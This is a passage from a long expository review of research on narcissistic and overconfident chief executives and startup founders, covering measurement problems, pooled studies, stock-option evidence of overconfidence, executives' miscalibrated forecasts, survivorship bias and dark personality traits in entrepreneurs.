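One indicator of narcissism, the ratio of a chief executive's pay to the second-in-command's, failed a separate check. *Are Narcissistic CEOs All That Bad?* (Tayan, 2021) describes a Stanford survey in which company directors rated 179 chief executives on a short version of the NPI. The more narcissistic executives earned a median of $10.3 million, a third more than the others, but their deputies also earned more. As a result, they earned 2.1 times their deputy's pay, compared with 2.3 times for the less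 narcissistic executives. If the directors judged correctly, the ratio does not identify narcissists.

### What 124 studies add up to

Honsová, Kubíček and Pauknerová (2026) pooled 124 studies of narcissistic chief executives from 2007 to 2025, all but five of them published. The results depended heavily on how researchers measured narcissism. When executives described themselves, narcissism often had a weak or negative link with company performance. When other people rated them, the link was small and positive. The narcissism index, signature size and similar measures gave mixed results, and the three researchers suspect that these may capture something other than narcissism.

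A study of 392 chief executives in American manufacturing found that companies with narcissistic leaders suffered more in the financial crisis but recovered better from it. A study of 92 chief executives of American banks found that banks with narcissistic leaders recovered worse. Differences between the two industries could explain the disagreement, but the researchers also used different versions of the narcissism index. The manufacturing study included pay ratios, while the bank study dropped them because they did not correlate well with the other indicators. It is therefore unclear from these results whether narcissism works differently in banks or the two teams measured different things.

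Much of the field has this difficulty. Researchers who get conflicting results tend to look for conditions under which narcissism helps or hurts, but Honsová argues in *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company* (Prague University of Economics and Business) that the conflict may come from poor measurement. A finding based on the index is therefore best read as a finding about executives with large photographs and high relative pay until someone repeats it with another measure. The pooled evidence supports neither the claim that narcissists make better chief executives nor the claim that they ruin companies.

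Better measures alone will not settle the matter, because people who rate a chief executive usually know how the company is doing. In the Stanford survey, listed companies with more narcissistic leaders had a median return of 4% a year, compared with 27% for the rest. This runs against the small positive link that Honsová and colleagues found for outside ratings in general. The comparison also rests on few people, since only about 32 of the 179 executives scored above the midpoint of the scale, and some of those ran private companies with no share price. Directors may also come to see a chief executive's behaviour as arrogant after the share price falls, even if they called the same behaviour confident while it was rising.

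### Narcissism and becoming a leader

The evidence is firmer on who becomes a leader, because most of it comes from ordinary people who took a proper questionnaire. Grijalva and colleagues pooled 18 samples with 3,131 people and found a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and leadership emergence, after correcting for random error in the measures. For leadership effectiveness, the correlation was close to zero, at 0.03 across 32 samples with 5,593 people. That figure excludes leaders' ratings of their own effectiveness, which had a correlation of 0.29 with narcissism, compared with 0.04 for ratings by their supervisors.

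Extraversion accounts for the link with emergence. In the pooled data, narcissism correlated 0.55 with extraversion, and extraversion correlated 0.33 with becoming a leader. These figures are enough to work out how strongly narcissism would predict emergence among people who are equally extraverted:

(0.16 − 0.55 × 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.55²) ≈ −0.03

The link between narcissism and being chosen as a leader is close to zero after subtracting the part that runs through extraversion and adjusting for the overlap between narcissism and extraversion. Groups seem to choose outgoing, assertive people, and narcissists benefit because they tend to be both.

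This makes the result less sinister, but a group that promotes extraverts will still promote more than its share of narcissists, whether or not it likes them. If a correlation of 0.16 held across the whole range of success, the most successful 1% would average about 0.43 standard deviations above the population in narcissism, and roughly 5.6% of them would be very high in it, compared with 2.3% of people in general. That assumption is generous, because 12 of the 18 samples were undergraduates, many of them in discussion groups with no appointed leader, and the correlation among working adults was 0.12.

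Narcissists also seem to lose some of their appeal as people get to know them. The correlation between narcissism and leadership emergence was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them longer, although the margins of error overlap. Grijalva and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students met for group discussions over several weeks. The students found the narcissists confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but hostile and cold by the end. Interviews show candidates at their best, so references from people who have worked with them for years should be more informative.

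The near-zero link between narcissism and leadership effectiveness may conceal a curved relationship. When Grijalva and colleagues examined six of the 32 samples, with 1,713 people, leaders with moderate narcissism tended to get the best ratings from their supervisors, and those at either extreme did worse. The curve accounted for less than half a percent of the differences in ratings and was clear in only two of the six samples when each was analyzed separately. The data came from Hogan Assessment Systems, which sells the narcissism test used and employs one of the researchers. Landay and colleagues found a similar slight curve for psychopathy. If both curves are real, a moderate score on either trait is little reason to doubt a leader, and the concern is with leaders who score very high.

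### How fast narcissists reach the top

Narcissistic managers may also reach the top sooner. Rovelli and Curnis (2020), in *The perks of narcissism*, studied 172 people and found that highly narcissistic people became chief executives faster, both in family firms and in other companies. According to an article on the website Pocket, they did so about 29% faster than an average candidate with similar qualifications.

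Rovelli and Curnis compared NPI scores with the career histories on people's CVs. People answered the questions after their promotions, so early success could have raised their scores. For example, someone who became a chief executive at 38 has some grounds for agreeing with the NPI statement "I have a natural talent for influencing people". The comparison also leaves out any narcissists who never reached the top. The researchers told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that it would be valuable to learn whether the manipulative side of narcissism helps people rise or only the socially acceptable side, such as authority and self-sufficiency.

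Barbara Nevicka and Constantine Sedikides have suggested a possible explanation for the faster promotion. According to PsyPost, they found that narcissistic employees act as if they had more power than they do, and that supervisors notice this and may later promote them. In the last of their studies, the supervisors read a textbook description of a narcissistic employee, who is much easier to recognise than a real one. The explanation does not apply to founders, because they appoint themselves.

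### Whether chief executives are more narcissistic than other people

Most of the studies compare chief executives only with one another. The narcissism index cannot be used to compare them with the public, because it relies on information that doesn't exist for most people, such as a portrait in an annual report and a comparison with a second-in-command. A "highly narcissistic" executive in this research is therefore one who scored high relative to other executives. Executives as a group could be more or less narcissistic than the public without affecting the results.

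Surveys of people who work with chief executives give a rough idea of how common narcissism is among them. In the Stanford survey, directors gave the typical executive a score of 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, and 18% of executives scored above 4. Tayan compares this with an estimate that 5% of Americans are narcissistic and concludes that narcissism may be up to three times as common among chief executives. But the 5% did not come from the same scale, and ordinary employees were not rated by their colleagues on it. Patrick Wright reports in HR Magazine that when 126 heads of human resources described their chief executives in 2016, only 5% of the executives clearly counted as narcissists, while 60% rated high in humility. By that count, narcissism would be no more common among chief executives than among Americans generally. Both groups of raters had reasons to be lenient, since directors can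 replace a chief executive and so share the blame for a bad one, and a head of human resources usually works for the chief executive.

The two groups in the simulation come closest to a comparison on one scale. Both took the same 37-item version of the NPI, though the directors took it in German. The 97 German directors averaged 13.6, and the 601 online participants, most of them American, averaged 12.1. The gap is less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and most of it may reflect the groups' sex ratios rather than leadership. Men in the online group scored nearly four points higher than women, and a much higher proportion of the German group were men. If the sexes differ as much in Germany, that alone would account for about one point of the 1.5-point gap.

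The type of narcissism matters more than the total score. The directors scored higher on items about leadership and authority (5.3 compared with 3.8), which a company head can agree with simply because they describe the job. They scored slightly lower on exploitation and entitlement, the items closest to disregard for others (1.9 compared with 2.3). Most of them ran businesses with 50 employees or fewer, so they may not resemble the heads of large corporations. Even so, these figures don't support the common belief that people at the top are much more narcissistic than everyone else.

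### Conduct in office

Acquisitions have been studied the longest. In *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking* (2011), Chatterjee and Hambrick followed up their first study with two more samples: 152 chief executives in computing, whose risky spending they tracked, and 131 in various industries who had made major acquisitions. For the second group, they measured the premium, which is the amount a buyer pays above the target company's previous market price. Most executives took bigger risks after good results and smaller ones after bad results. Highly narcissistic executives responded much less to results but were especially emboldened by media praise and awards. If that is right, such leaders are less likely to become cautious after a bad year and may make a reckless purchase after a flattering magazine profile. However, both samples depend on the narcissism index, and overconfident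 executives could make some of the same deals without wanting admiration.

The research on lawsuits uses a better measure, employees' ratings of their chief executive. O'Reilly, Doerr and Chatman (2018) collected these ratings at 32 companies for *See You in Court*. Companies with more narcissistic leaders were more often involved in litigation, and their cases lasted longer. The sample is small, and years of litigation may have worsened employees' opinions of their chief executive, so the researchers also ran two experiments. When deciding whether to settle a case, narcissistic participants paid less attention to objective estimates of the risk and were less willing to take expert advice. This is some of the stronger evidence on conduct because the field data and the experiments agree and have different weaknesses.

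The evidence on fraud is less clear. O'Reilly and colleagues cite studies that connect narcissistic chief executives with aggressive tax avoidance, manipulated earnings and a higher risk of fraud. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface*, by Junge, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2024), lists managerial fraud among the findings in its literature review, but also includes a 2023 study that linked narcissism to less corporate misconduct. The fraud finding comes from Rijsenbilt and Commandeur (2013), who measured narcissism with a 15-part score that counts awards, use of the company jet, and the number and value of acquisitions. This score rises with a company's size and ambition as well as its leader's vanity. Acquisitions, for example, raise the score and also complicate the accounts.

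Narcissistic chief executives appear to do more for social causes, at least on paper. In the Stanford survey, their companies had a median score of 54 out of 100 for environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, compared with 45 for the others, and other researchers have linked narcissism to spending on corporate social responsibility. One explanation is that good works attract publicity. This would also fit with the evidence of irresponsible behaviour, which includes more crises over harmful products, in research cited by Junge and colleagues, and tax avoidance, which saves money without drawing attention. Company size could explain part of the ESG result. The second-in-command at these companies was unusually well paid, which suggests that the companies were large, and large companies can afford staff to improve their ratings.

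Narcissistic leaders may also change who surrounds them. Junge and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to score 12,791 executives at 1,582 American corporations for narcissism, which let them include senior managers who never appear in an annual report. They found substantial support for their predictions that narcissistic chief executives would bring in more narcissistic colleagues and lose more of their senior managers. However, a profile written to impress recruiters is an imperfect guide to character. The heads of human resources in Wright's survey reported less trust and camaraderie in teams under narcissistic chief executives.

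Boards are supposed to correct this, but they may be weaker under narcissistic chief executives. Wright found that boards with a narcissistic chief executive took less responsibility for succession planning and gave it lower priority. In the Stanford results, narcissistic executives more often led companies with some shareholder-friendly rules, such as yearly elections for every director, but they were also slightly more likely to lead companies with unequal voting rights. If the chief executive holds the shares with extra votes, the other shareholders may be unable to remove the directors, even if they own most of the company.

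## Overconfidence in executives and founders

A chief executive can make a bad acquisition out of vanity or by honestly overestimating what it will earn. Overconfidence, which is not a dark trait, causes the second kind of mistake. It can be very costly when one person controls a large company.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Overestimation is rating one's performance too highly, as when a manager is sure she can rescue a failing subsidiary in a year but needs three. Overplacement is rating oneself too highly relative to others. Overprecision is being too sure of what one knows, which leads people to give ranges that are too narrow. If a forecaster gives many ranges and is 80% sure of each, about 80% of them should contain the right answer. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) call it miscalibration when far fewer do, in *Managerial Miscalibration*.

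Optimism differs from overprecision in that an optimist's central forecast is too high, whereas an overprecise person's range is too narrow, wherever its centre lies. Someone who predicts that sales will fall by between 9% and 11% is pessimistic, but is also overprecise if sales often move by 30% in a year. Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, add that overconfidence is about oneself, such as overrating one's skill as a manager, while expecting too much of the American economy is only optimism.

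An overconfident engineer may badly underestimate how long a product will take and not care who gets the credit, while a narcissist may know exactly how good he is and still demand praise. Salesmanship, unlike overconfidence, involves no error of judgement. A founder who tells investors that success is nearly certain is overconfident if the claim is sincere, but is misleading them if the founder privately puts the odds at one in five. Because the claim sounds the same in both cases, researchers look for signs of what people really believe, such as where they keep their own money.

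Even then, some cases are hard to classify. Wayne Huizenga ran the video-rental company Blockbuster and made seven acquisitions in seven years. In 1989, amid concerns about Blockbuster's accounting, the Wall Street Journal called him "ebullient in his optimism" and determined to punish investors betting against the shares. He had an obvious reason to sound confident in public. But he also kept some of his stock options until their final year, which left his wealth exposed to Blockbuster's share price, so he probably meant some of what he said. Business Week later called his approach to buying film studios conservative, because he built up stakes in them first. Sincere optimism is also overconfidence only if it is excessive, which is difficult to establish from one company's history.

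### Chief executives who keep their stock options

Malmendier and Tate classify Huizenga as overconfident because of those options. A stock option lets an executive buy company shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant, for up to ten years. If the fixed price is $10 and the shares rise to $14, the executive can buy at $10, sell immediately and keep $4 a share. An ordinary investor would do better to wait, since the shares may rise further and the investor can spread the risk over other companies. A chief executive can't sell the options or legally bet against the company to offset the risk, and already depends on the company for pay and reputation, so one who dislikes risk should cash in once the shares have risen far enough.

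Using data on 394 large American companies from 1980 to 1994, Malmendier and Tate classified chief executives as overconfident if they had at least once kept a stock option into its last year even though the shares started that year at least 40% above the exercise price. The 40% threshold comes from a model that assumes a particular level of risk aversion, but the exact figure made little difference. For the median option kept this long, the shares were worth about three and a half times the exercise price.

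Overconfident chief executives made at least one acquisition in 16% of the years they were observed, compared with 11% for the others. Their odds of buying a company in a given year were 65% higher. In the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares lost an average of 0.90% under overconfident executives and 0.12% under the rest, after adjusting for market movements. Overconfident executives made up 10.8% of the chief executives, but their bids accounted for $2.15 billion of the $4.39 billion that shareholders of the buying companies lost.

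The link between overconfidence and acquisitions was strongest for purchases in unrelated industries that the company could pay for without raising outside money. This fits the theory that a chief executive who overrates the company will think investors are undervaluing its shares, and so will be reluctant to issue new ones to pay for a deal. Malmendier and Tate had reported a similar pattern in investment in 2005. Under overconfident chief executives, spending on things like plant and equipment depended more heavily on how much cash the company had generated, especially in companies that relied on issuing shares. Such a company may spend too much when it has plenty of cash and pass up good projects when it has little.

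Executives might keep an option for reasons other than overconfidence. If they had inside information that the shares would rise, they should have gained by waiting, but on average they did not. They would have earned more by cashing in up to five years earlier and investing the money in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, although the gain from doing so one year earlier was small enough to be chance. Procrastination is unlikely, because more than two-thirds of them had made other trades in their personal holdings during the previous two years. Empire-builders, who buy companies for the sake of power knowing that shareholders will lose, would want less of their own money in the company.

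Risk tolerance is harder to rule out. Malmendier and Tate argue that an executive who is only more tolerant of risk would still choose good deals and would have no reason to avoid paying with shares. But *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions* (Graham, Harvey and Puri, 2013) tested executives' risk tolerance directly and found that companies with more risk-tolerant chief executives made more acquisitions. Some of the executives who kept their options may therefore have been tolerant of risk rather than overconfident.

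Malmendier and Tate also measured overconfidence by comparing how often business newspapers and magazines called each chief executive "confident" or "optimistic" with how often they used words like "cautious" and "frugal". Executives with more of the confident descriptions had 1.8 times the odds of making a first acquisition, or 2.5 times after adjusting for things like age and education. It is encouraging that two such different measures gave similar results, but the correlation between them was only 0.1, so they mostly identified different executives as overconfident.

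### How often finance chiefs' forecasts are right

Surveys can measure overprecision more directly, because the researchers can check the answers. Every quarter between 2001 and 2011, Ben-David and colleagues asked American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, to predict the return on the S&P 500 over the next year. The executives also gave an 80% range, with a low figure they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a high figure they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

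The actual return fell inside the range in only 36% of more than 13,300 forecasts. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide. A range would have needed to be about 42 points wide to cover 80% of the market's past returns, and only 3.4% of the executives gave one that wide.

The number of forecasts makes the result look more certain than it is, because everyone in a given survey predicted the same return. Ten years of one-year returns is a small sample, and it included the financial crisis. None of the 280 finance chiefs surveyed at the start of 2008 gave a range that included the coming crash. But even in the calmest quarters, only 59% of returns fell inside the ranges. Only 5–8% of the people invited to each survey answered, and those who did may not be typical.

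The finance chiefs were not too optimistic on average. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the data to 2017 and found that the average forecast return was about 5%, which matched the average actual return. But the chiefs' ranges contained the actual return only 31.5% of the time, and 24% of the time in the surveys after the original study. Narrow ranges alone are enough to explain this. If yearly returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 17.1 points, the figure for these years, a range 14.3 points wide and centred on the true average will contain about 32% of them.

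Executives learned very little from experience. After their range missed, they widened the next one by an average of 2 points, but they needed to widen it by more than 25. They adjusted less with each miss, and by the ninth the researchers could detect no change. The executives who started with the worst record also learned least, widening their ranges by 3% after a miss, compared with 24% for those who started with the best. Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model of learning in which people who are very sure of a belief treat each surprise as weak evidence against it.

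Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects. Errors about projects matter more, because a finance chief's job does not depend on predicting the market. These executives' companies tended to invest and borrow more, although the researchers could not establish that overprecision was the cause. They also cite a study of 50 years of surveys in Japan, which found that chief executives there were similarly miscalibrated.

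Students, doctors, nurses and clinical psychologists also give ranges that are too narrow or trust their information too much, so these findings don't show that executives are worse than other people. The finance chiefs seem to have a common human weakness that persisted despite their success in business.

### Whether chief executives are more optimistic than the public

Graham and colleagues gave executives standard psychological tests of optimism and risk tolerance and compared the answers with published results for ordinary people. The chief executives were much more optimistic than the public, and much more tolerant of risk than people of similar age. The Fuqua School of Business reports in *Study: CEOs Are More Optimistic, More Open To Risk* that 80% of American chief executives counted as "very optimistic", compared with 65% of finance chiefs. Only 5% of the finance chiefs considered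 themselves more optimistic than their chief executive.

High optimism may be justified. The test asks about a person's general outlook, and people who have risen to the top of a company have had more reason than most to expect things to go well. Graham and colleagues surveyed the executives only once, so they could not tell whether optimists become chief executives or whether the job makes people optimistic. They also note that companies may choose leaders to suit their plans. A fast-growing company, for example, may look for someone comfortable with risk. Executives may also have given the answers they thought a leader should give.

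### What founders expect

Founders have even more reason to be optimistic about their companies, since few people start a business they expect to fail. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 members of an American small-business association who had recently become owners. They asked each owner to rate the odds of success, from 0 to 10 chances in 10, first for their own business and then for "any business like yours".

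| | Own business | Any similar business |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |
| Share giving odds of 7 in 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| Share giving odds of 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |

The answers show signs of all three forms of overconfidence. Earlier research suggested that between 50% and 71% of businesses close or change hands within five years, so average odds of 8.1 out of 10 look like overestimation. Most owners (68%) rated their own chances above those of similar businesses and only 5% rated them lower, which suggests overplacement. A third were certain they would succeed, which suggests overprecision.

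The comparison with failure rates is the weakest of these. The survey did not define success, and an owner who sells a business at a profit has succeeded, even though the statistics count the business as changing hands. The typical owner had also been in business for a year, so the quickest failures had already dropped out. The comparison with similar businesses avoids most of these problems because the owners answered both questions at the same time, presumably with the same idea of success.

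Well-prepared owners were only slightly more confident than the rest. Education, experience, starting capital and other factors that earlier studies had linked to success accounted for only about 1% of the differences in the odds of success that owners gave their businesses. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate the merits of a choice after making it. If so, some of the owners' confidence was a result of becoming owners rather than a reason for it. The owners meant what they said, since the median owner was working at least 60 hours a week and half had invested $20,000 or more.

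These were mostly ordinary small businesses, nearly half of them in retail, and about 30% of the owners had bought an existing firm. In a 1997 study closer to technology, Lowell Busenitz and Jay Barney compared founders of companies that made plastics, electronics and instruments with managers at publicly owned organisations that had more than 10,000 employees. The founders were more overconfident than the managers. They also relied more on representativeness, which here means drawing broad conclusions from a few observations. For example, a founder might decide that a large market exists after talking to three enthusiastic customers.

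That habit may be useful to founders, who often have to act before good information exists, whereas a manager in a large company can commission a report. The comparison doesn't show whether overconfident people start companies or whether running one makes people overconfident. It also doesn't cover chief executives of large companies, because each manager in it ran only part of a business. Neither study of founders measured dark traits.

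### Overconfidence and company performance

Pooled evidence suggests that companies with more overconfident chief executives perform slightly better overall, despite the harm from bad acquisitions. In *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2023) combined 50 samples and found a correlation of 0.13 between a chief executive's overconfidence and the company's performance, after correcting for random error in the measures. They compare the uncorrected correlation of 0.10 to a success rate of 55% for companies with more overconfident leaders and 45% for the others.

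Miao and colleagues estimated that the true correlation lies between −0.07 and 0.32 in most settings, so overconfidence may do some harm in a few places and noticeable good in others. The correlation was 0.15 in countries where people tend to be assertive and 0.05 where they are less so. The study gives little guidance on technology companies, because only two samples came from high-technology industries and their correlation of 0.03 was too weak to distinguish from zero.

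One explanation for the positive average is that overconfident leaders try more new things. Earlier studies cited by Miao and colleagues found that these leaders' companies produced more patents and that other inventors cited those patents more often. Miao and colleagues concluded that a bolder strategy, with more innovation and risk-taking, explains the whole link with performance. By their own figures, however, it explains only part of the link, because the correlation they calculate through bolder strategy is 0.05, less than half of the overall 0.13.

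Other researchers are less sure of a benefit. Kowalzick, Ahrens and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits*, call the evidence on performance inconclusive and argue that overconfidence can help or hinder the rescue of a struggling company. Agarwal, Edacherian and colleagues (2025), in *Governance beyond borders*, call the effects ambiguous.

Part of the correlation may come from how researchers measure overconfidence. Forty of the 50 samples used Malmendier and Tate's measure or an adaptation of it. To count as overconfident on the basic version, a chief executive must hold options on shares that have risen well above the options' exercise price. The head of a company whose shares have fallen can't qualify, however overconfident he is. Malmendier and Tate addressed this in a second version, which compares only executives whose shares had already risen by at least 67%, but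 adaptations don't necessarily include this restriction.

Another problem is that samples can leave out companies that failed. Malmendier and Tate's data, for instance, include only companies that appeared at least four times on Forbes magazine's lists of the largest American companies, which would usually exclude a company that collapsed after one huge gamble. If overconfident leaders gamble more, such a sample will include the gambles that paid off but leave out many that failed.

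### How luck favours the bold

Selection of this kind can fill the top of an industry with bold people even if they are no better at running companies. Imagine 1,000 equally able founders. Half are bold and stake everything on a long shot, which gives each of them a 5% chance of extreme success. The other half are cautious and have a 1% chance. The expected numbers of winners are

500 × 0.05 = 25 bold founders

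500 × 0.01 = 5 cautious founders

so 25 of the 30 winners, or about 83%, are bold. Someone who studied only the winners might conclude that boldness is a mark of talent. But all the founders were equally able, and 475 of the 500 bold ones did not achieve extreme success.

Boldness may even be the worse strategy on average. Suppose that extreme success is worth $20 million, that bold founders who miss it end up with nothing, and that cautious founders who miss it still build a business worth $1 million. The bold founders then average $1 million each and the cautious ones $1.19 million. If the worthless companies close and drop out of the records, the surviving bold companies are worth $20 million each, while the cautious ones still average $1.19 million. A researcher with data only on survivors would find that bold founders did about 17 times as well, even though their average across all companies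 was lower.

Overconfidence is one reason people take such bets. A founder who mistakes a 5% chance for a 50% chance will accept a gamble that a better judge of the odds would refuse. According to Ben-David and colleagues, Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor argued in 2008 that overconfident managers who take large risks tend either to reach the top or to get fired, while other managers end up in between.

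Real founders differ in ability, and many successful ones are surely bold and skilled. The example shows only that a large share of bold people among the winners is not evidence of good judgement, because luck alone would produce it. A better test would compare everyone who took similar risks, including those who failed, or check the forecasts founders made before they knew the outcome.

Success can also make overconfidence worse. If the 25 bold winners all tried again with the same odds, only one or two would be likely to succeed. But each would remember succeeding against long odds and might reasonably take that as proof of skill. Ben-David and colleagues cite a study of professional stock market forecasters in Germany, who became more overconfident after their forecasts proved right.

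## What is known about technology founders

Overconfidence leads some people to start companies. It is harder to tell whether dark traits do the same, partly because researchers call very different people "entrepreneurs". In *The role of narcissism in entrepreneurial activity*, Burger, Kanbach and Kraus (2023) reviewed 75 papers and found that the word could mean anyone from a student who hopes to start a business to a hired manager at a technology company. Eleven of the papers were about intentions to start a business, and only six were about narcissism and business performance.

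Headlines about founders tend to merge four groups.

| Group | What they have done | Evidence on dark traits |
|---|---|---|
| People who would like to start a business | Said so on a questionnaire | Plenty, mostly from students and employees |
| The self-employed and small-business owners | Run a business, usually for a steady profit | A moderate amount, mostly self-reported |
| Founders of venture-backed companies | Persuaded professional investors to pay for rapid growth | Little, and most of it indirect |
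| Founders of giant technology companies | Built one of a handful of dominant firms | Almost none beyond anecdotes |

Many students who like the idea of running a business never start one, most business owners never look for venture capital, and very few venture-backed companies become giants. A trait that is common among people who want to found a company could therefore be rare among those who succeed, or the reverse.

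### Wanting to start a business

Studies of people's intentions to start a business agree that dark traits matter but disagree about which ones. *Effect of Narcissism, Psychopathy, and Machiavellianism on Entrepreneurial Intention* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 334 MBA students at Tianjin University in China, found that the three traits together predicted a stronger intention. *Selfish personalities influencing start-up intention and motivation* found that narcissism and Machiavellianism predicted it in Vietnam but psychopathy did not. Two earlier Western studies had found a link only for narcissism. *Your Dark Side Can Motivate You to Start a Business* (2025) reports that Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted employees' intentions even after accounting for ordinary traits such as extraversion. Narcissism is the most consistent predictor, but the results vary too much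 for any single one to deserve much weight.

Saying yes on a questionnaire also commits a student to nothing. A narcissistic student may rate himself as likely to start a company because he thinks highly of his abilities, just as he might rate himself as likely to write a good novel. The results from Tianjin fit this explanation, because students' confidence that they could run a business accounted for part of the link between dark traits and intentions. Burger and colleagues note that the link between narcissism and intentions seems especially strong in people who have not yet founded anything.

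Some of the research is also partly circular. PsyPost's *These two dark personality traits are significant predictors of entrepreneurial spirit* describes a survey of 591 Spanish workers, some of them self-employed, in which narcissism and psychopathy predicted "entrepreneurial tendencies". These tendencies often include a taste for risk and a desire for control. Psychopathy includes thrill-seeking and narcissism includes dominance, so some correlation is almost guaranteed, even among people who never start a company.

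People with different dark traits may want to start a business for different reasons. In the Vietnamese study, Machiavellianism and psychopathy were associated with selfish motives for starting one, while narcissism was associated with wanting to start one that helps society. This doesn't necessarily mean that narcissists are kinder than they seem, since founding a company with a noble purpose can bring a lot of admiration. A founder's stated mission is therefore poor evidence of good or bad character.

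### Teenagers who broke the rules

Studies that follow people from youth avoid many of these problems because they record who later starts a business. In *Smart and Illicit* (2017), the economists Ross Levine and Yona Rubinstein used an American survey that began in 1979 with people aged 14 to 22. They separated those who later owned incorporated businesses from other self-employed people. Incorporation limits what owners can lose if the business fails, so it suits people with larger or riskier plans. Owners of incorporated businesses did work that demanded more analytical skill, while the other self-employed people did relatively more manual work.

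As teenagers, future owners of incorporated businesses tended to score higher on aptitude tests, have higher self-esteem and take part in more illicit activities, such as shoplifting and drug use. Levine and Rubinstein found that the combination of high ability and rule-breaking helped explain both who came to own an incorporated business and how much they earned.

The study's participants described their misconduct before most of them had careers, so later success in business cannot have coloured their answers. But the study did not test for dark traits, and breaking rules at 16 is a weak sign of callousness. Teenagers shoplift because they are bored or because their friends do it, and such behaviour is closer to the impulsive part of psychopathy than to the cold, manipulative part. The future owners also tended to come from better-off families, whose teenagers can often get into trouble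 without lasting damage to their prospects. A poorer teenager who did the same things might have got a criminal record and never started a company.

Incorporated owners are also a much broader group than technology founders. They include dentists, builders and consultants, and few raise venture capital. The results make it plausible that some willingness to break rules helps people build a business, but they don't show whether it helps people build very large ones.

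### Dark traits and the performance of new companies

Katrina Brownell, who studies entrepreneurship at the University of Southern California, reports in *Do Nice Entrepreneurs Finish Last?* that people high in any of the three dark traits are drawn to entrepreneurship, but that only narcissism is associated with better performance by the new business. The summary gives the direction of these links but not their size, so they could be as weak as most other correlations between personality and success. It also doesn't consistently distinguish being attracted to entrepreneurship from becoming an entrepreneur, which the studies of students show can be very different.

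*The Triad Divided* (Brownell, Quinn and Bolinger, 2024) suggests that linear correlations miss part of the relationship between founders' dark traits and company performance. In its two studies of founders, companies performed best when founders had moderate levels of Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and worse when those levels were extreme. Narcissism had a positive link with performance instead of the curved one the researchers had expected.

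The two sets of results are compatible. Suppose that equal numbers of founders have low, moderate and high Machiavellianism, and that their companies' sales grow by an average of 10%, 20% and 10% a year. Sales grow twice as fast at companies with moderately Machiavellian founders, but the best straight line through the averages is flat. A researcher who looked only for a linear relationship would therefore find zero correlation and conclude that Machiavellianism made no difference.

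Brownell and colleagues attribute much of the curve to how freely people in the company share knowledge. In *Is Being a Narcissist Good for Entrepreneurial Profitability and Growth?*, Brownell told USC Marshall that founders with moderate levels of Machiavellianism or psychopathy discouraged personal conflict in their teams and encouraged people to share what they knew. Founders with extreme levels became openly aggressive and exploitative, and their mistreatment of one person spread through the team.

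The positive result for narcissism needs more caution because the researchers had predicted something else and explained the result afterwards. Brownell suggests that very narcissistic founders see the company as part of themselves and so avoid abusing the people it depends on. That is possible, but other evidence is less favourable to narcissism. Yik Kiu Leung and colleagues examined six samples of students, employees and business owners from France, Japan and the Netherlands, and the title of a 2021 PsyPost article gives their main result: *Narcissism is associated with entrepreneurial intention but not business success*. *Million dollar personality*, a review of research on crowdfunding, cites studies in which narcissistic managers benefited less from an entrepreneurial strategy than other managers did.

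Differences in company age might explain some of the disagreement. Burger and colleagues argue that narcissism helps most at the start, when a founder works largely alone and has to keep going despite bad news, and does more harm once the founder manages many people. Working longer hours can make up for a founder's poor listening when there are three employees, but not when there are 300. The argument fits the available studies, although it relies partly on research into chief executives of established companies, where the pooled results are mixed.

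The omission of failures is a more serious problem, as it is in research on overconfidence. None of the studies that Burger and colleagues reviewed included failed startups, although most startups fail.

*Lions, Bees, and Chameleons* (2025) sorted 28,853 entrepreneurs into three profiles according to their dark traits and how they saw their role as founders. All of them were still active in business, so the study cannot show how many people with each profile had already given up. It also compares entrepreneurs only with one another, so it cannot show whether they have darker traits than people in other jobs.

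### Personality inferred from founders' posts

*The impact of founder personalities on startup success* (Paul McCarthy and colleagues, 2023), the largest study of startup founders, examined 21,187 startups from around the world. The researchers used software to estimate the founders' personalities from their Twitter posts instead of giving them a questionnaire. They counted a startup as successful if another company had bought it, it had bought another company, or it had listed its shares on a stock exchange.

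Successful founders stood out for their love of novelty, high energy and low modesty, but they did not all have the same personality. The researchers identified six types of founder, and startups with larger teams of people with different personalities were more likely to succeed.

Modesty is one part of agreeableness, a broad trait that also includes sympathy, trust and cooperation. People who score low on modesty like attention and think well of themselves, but may still care about others. Low modesty is closest to the self-promoting side of narcissism, which Horsten and colleagues found fits the common core of dark traits least well. The study is therefore evidence that successful founders promote themselves, but much weaker evidence that they are generally disagreeable. It did not measure callousness or any dark trait.

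Inferred scores are also too imprecise to judge one person. Suppose that the software's estimates of a trait have a correlation of 0.3 with questionnaire scores, which is a plausible figure for this kind of method. If the software places someone in the more modest half of the population, the chance that a questionnaire would do the same is

0.5 + arcsin(0.3) ÷ π ≈ 0.60

or 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

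Averaging over thousands of people mostly cancels out random errors of this kind, but not errors that affect all founders in the same way. There is good reason to expect some of these, because founders use social media to promote their companies, and software could easily mistake a product announcement for immodesty and high energy. Founders of successful companies also have more good news to announce, and some have staff who write their posts. Part of the difference between founders and other people may therefore come from their job rather than their personality.

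### Whether investors favour narcissistic founders

Burger and colleagues searched work published up to October 2022 and found no studies of whether narcissism affects how much venture capital a founder raises. People often assume that venture capitalists, the professional investors who buy shares in young companies, favor narcissists. The assumption is reasonable, because their profits usually come from a few enormous successes, which gives them a reason to back people with extreme ambitions. Burger and colleagues also cite research in which the founder's personality was a significant factor in early investment decisions.

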